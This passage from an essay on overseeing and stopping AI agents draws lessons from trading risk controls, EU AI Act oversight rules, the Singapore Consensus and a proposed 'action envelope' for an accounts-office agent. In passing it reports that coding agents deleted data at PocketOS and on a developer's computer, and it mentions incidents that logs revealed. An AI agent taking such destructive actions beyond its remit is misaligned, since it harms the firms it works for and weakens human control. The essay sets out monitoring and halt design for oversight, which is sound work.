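Stock markets faced a similar problem years before AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The loss would be smaller, since the shares have some value, but the broker might not have the money to pay for them.

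Some brokers then let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. One estimate that the SEC cited put this "naked" access at 38% of daily trading volume in the United States. The regulator's new rule, 15c3-5, effectively banned it. Under the rule, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets it out, brokers need controls designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit
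- orders whose price or size exceeds set limits
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Credit limits cap total exposure, and price and size limits lower *h*. The duplicate check catches repeated orders, a common fault, before they reach the market. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

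The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, also requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. This limits further losses but doesn't undo completed trades. The Commission also expects a firm to know at all times which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Without this information, staff might have to stop everything or, as at Knight Capital, guess where the fault lies.

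Alerts about unexpected trading must reach staff within five seconds of the event, and firms must test how they would contact people with enough authority outside trading hours. According to a companion standard for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, alerts have to come this quickly to be effective. In five seconds, the faulty program in the SEC's example would still send 5,000 orders worth $30 million, which is why the checks before each order matter so much. The accounts agent makes only one or two payments in that time, so an equally fast alert would be ample for the accounts office if a person or program acted on it.

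The record of the American rule is mixed. Brokers had to comply by July 2011, and Knight Capital lost over $460 million a year later. FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, reported in 2021 that some firms had no pre-trade limits for certain markets, and that some had no procedures for raising a limit during the day and ensuring that it was lowered again. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, temporary changes were still a problem in 2026, and some firms set unreasonable limits or relied on several separate controls without considering their combined effect. These findings show which faults persist, but not how many losses the rule has prevented, because a blocked order does no visible damage.

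Both of the later faults could easily occur in the accounts office. A manager might raise the agent's cap to clear a month-end backlog and forget to lower it. If the firm ran three agents, each with its own cap of 100 payments an hour, each would stay within its limit, but together they would make three times as many payments as the reviewers could check. The expected loss would rise from €1,700 to €5,100.

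Trading is also easier to limit than most of the work agents do. Every order has a price, a quantity and a customer in fixed fields, so a program can check them against preset limits almost instantly. Payments are similar, but an email to a supplier or a script that reorganises files has no single number that shows whether it is dangerous.

### Rules and guidance for AI agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, override or reverse their output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to bring them to "a halt in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU has delayed this obligation until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

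Many agents fall outside the high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws that different kinds of agents trigger. It classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, and an accounting agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. It doesn't list accounting agents that only process invoices as high-risk, or coding agents, although coding agents caused the deletions at PocketOS and on the developer's computer.

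Even for high-risk systems, the requirement is much less specific than the trading rules, with no deadline for alerts and no limit on the acts a system may carry out before someone checks them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires suppliers to provide means of oversight but doesn't clearly oblige the organisations using the system to put complex ones in place. They also call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its acts. Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the standard on logging and human oversight was still a draft and that the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.

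The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers more practical advice, though nobody has to follow it. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May, and more than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed. Its main subject is research priorities, but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. On stopping them, it recommends that:

- the controls for stopping an agent run outside the agent, where it cannot alter them
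- operators can slow, pause or isolate an agent as well as shut it down
- whoever controls the agent's working environment can reverse its effects, for example by grouping acts so that a person can undo them together
- monitoring does not depend on the agent's own reports.

The same guidance suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves reviewers' time, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent won't make rare errors. An agent that makes one irreversible mistake in 100,000 acts has about a 90% chance of completing its first 10,000 without one. The guidance calls for more research on how well such practices work in real use.

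### Approving a set of reversible actions in advance

Ghanem proposed in July 2026 that people should approve an "action envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take on its own within fixed limits. The actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs a person's approval, and if it cannot wait for approval, the agent may not take it. A named person sets the envelope and is accountable for the results.

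Five properties determine how much freedom the agent gets: how serious an error would be, whether the firm can undo it, whether there is time for a person to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". The proposal is for security software, but the accounts office could use it in much the same way.

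| Act | Can the firm undo it? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match an invoice to its order | Yes | The agent |
| Pay a known supplier, with a two-day hold | Yes, for two days | The agent, within its cap; the supervisor checks a sample |
| Pay a new bank account | Perhaps not, once the money has gone | The supervisor, each time |
| Delete old records | Only if a separate copy exists | The supervisor, each time |
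| Raise the agent's cap | Yes, but not the extra payments made meanwhile | The finance director |

This arrangement uses the supervisor's time well, and it means someone decides before the agent starts what it may do. But that person has to judge correctly which acts can be reversed, and a combination of acts can be harder to reverse than a single one. For example, the firm can change a supplier's bank details back, but it cannot recover the money the agent sent to the wrong account in the meantime.

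Ghanem also predicts that, when there are many acts to check, reviewing a sample of those within a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than approving each one. The article presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. In the accounts office, a supervisor who checks one payment in ten and recognises 10% of the overpayments among them catches 1% of all overpayments. If she instead spent 3.6 seconds approving each payment, she would catch more as long as she still recognised over 1% of the overpayments, and she would stop them before they went out. The prediction therefore holds only if her accuracy falls more steeply than the time she spends on each payment. Fatigue and habit could have that effect, but nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

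### Whether agents are easier to watch and stop than employees

Some of these safeguards have no real equivalent for employees, so a firm that uses them well could have more control over an agent than over a clerk.

One advantage of agents is that a firm can log every file they read, every command they send and often their written reasoning, whereas a clerk's reasons for paying an invoice usually go unrecorded. Once the firm finds one overpayment, it can search the logs for others with the same cause and ask the suppliers for the money back. Anthropic used logs to find its first three incidents within about a day of looking.

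But some of those logs had gone unread for months, and a log shortens the detection lag only if a person or a program reads it. When an agent makes 1,000 payments an hour, the reader is generally a program, which may miss the same errors as the agent.

An agent's access is also easier to withdraw than an employee's. Revoking a key can take seconds and requires neither proof of wrongdoing nor a hearing. If the firm suspended a clerk every time a payment looked odd, it would often punish an innocent person and soon have trouble keeping staff. Pausing an agent on weak evidence is unfair to no one, so the firm could act on doubtful signs that it would ignore in an employee. This could shorten the containment lag considerably.

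The halt works only if the firm is ready to use it. After the alert in July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. A sudden stop can also cause damage. If someone revokes the accounts agent's key when it has moved half of the supplier records to a new system, the firm is left with two incomplete lists. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after a consequential and irreversible act. Ghanem recommends practising halts and recording how long they take.

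Software can also check an agent's work more thoroughly than a manager can check a clerk's, and it works equally well at any hour. Before giving an agent access to real money, the firm can test it on thousands of invented invoices and repeat the test after every change. If the firm finds a fault, it can correct every copy of the agent at once instead of retraining a hundred people.

There is some evidence that automatic checking works well on suitable tasks. Ghanem describes the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which programs searched for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. However, a security flaw is often easier to confirm than a misread price, because a test can show that the flawed software crashes.

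Being able to pause an agent at any time also becomes less useful as the firm comes to depend on the agent. While the clerks are still there, they can take over the urgent invoices. Once the agent has replaced a hundred of them, a one-day pause leaves up to 24,000 invoices unpaid, so a manager who is unsure whether an alarm is real has a strong reason to keep the agent running.
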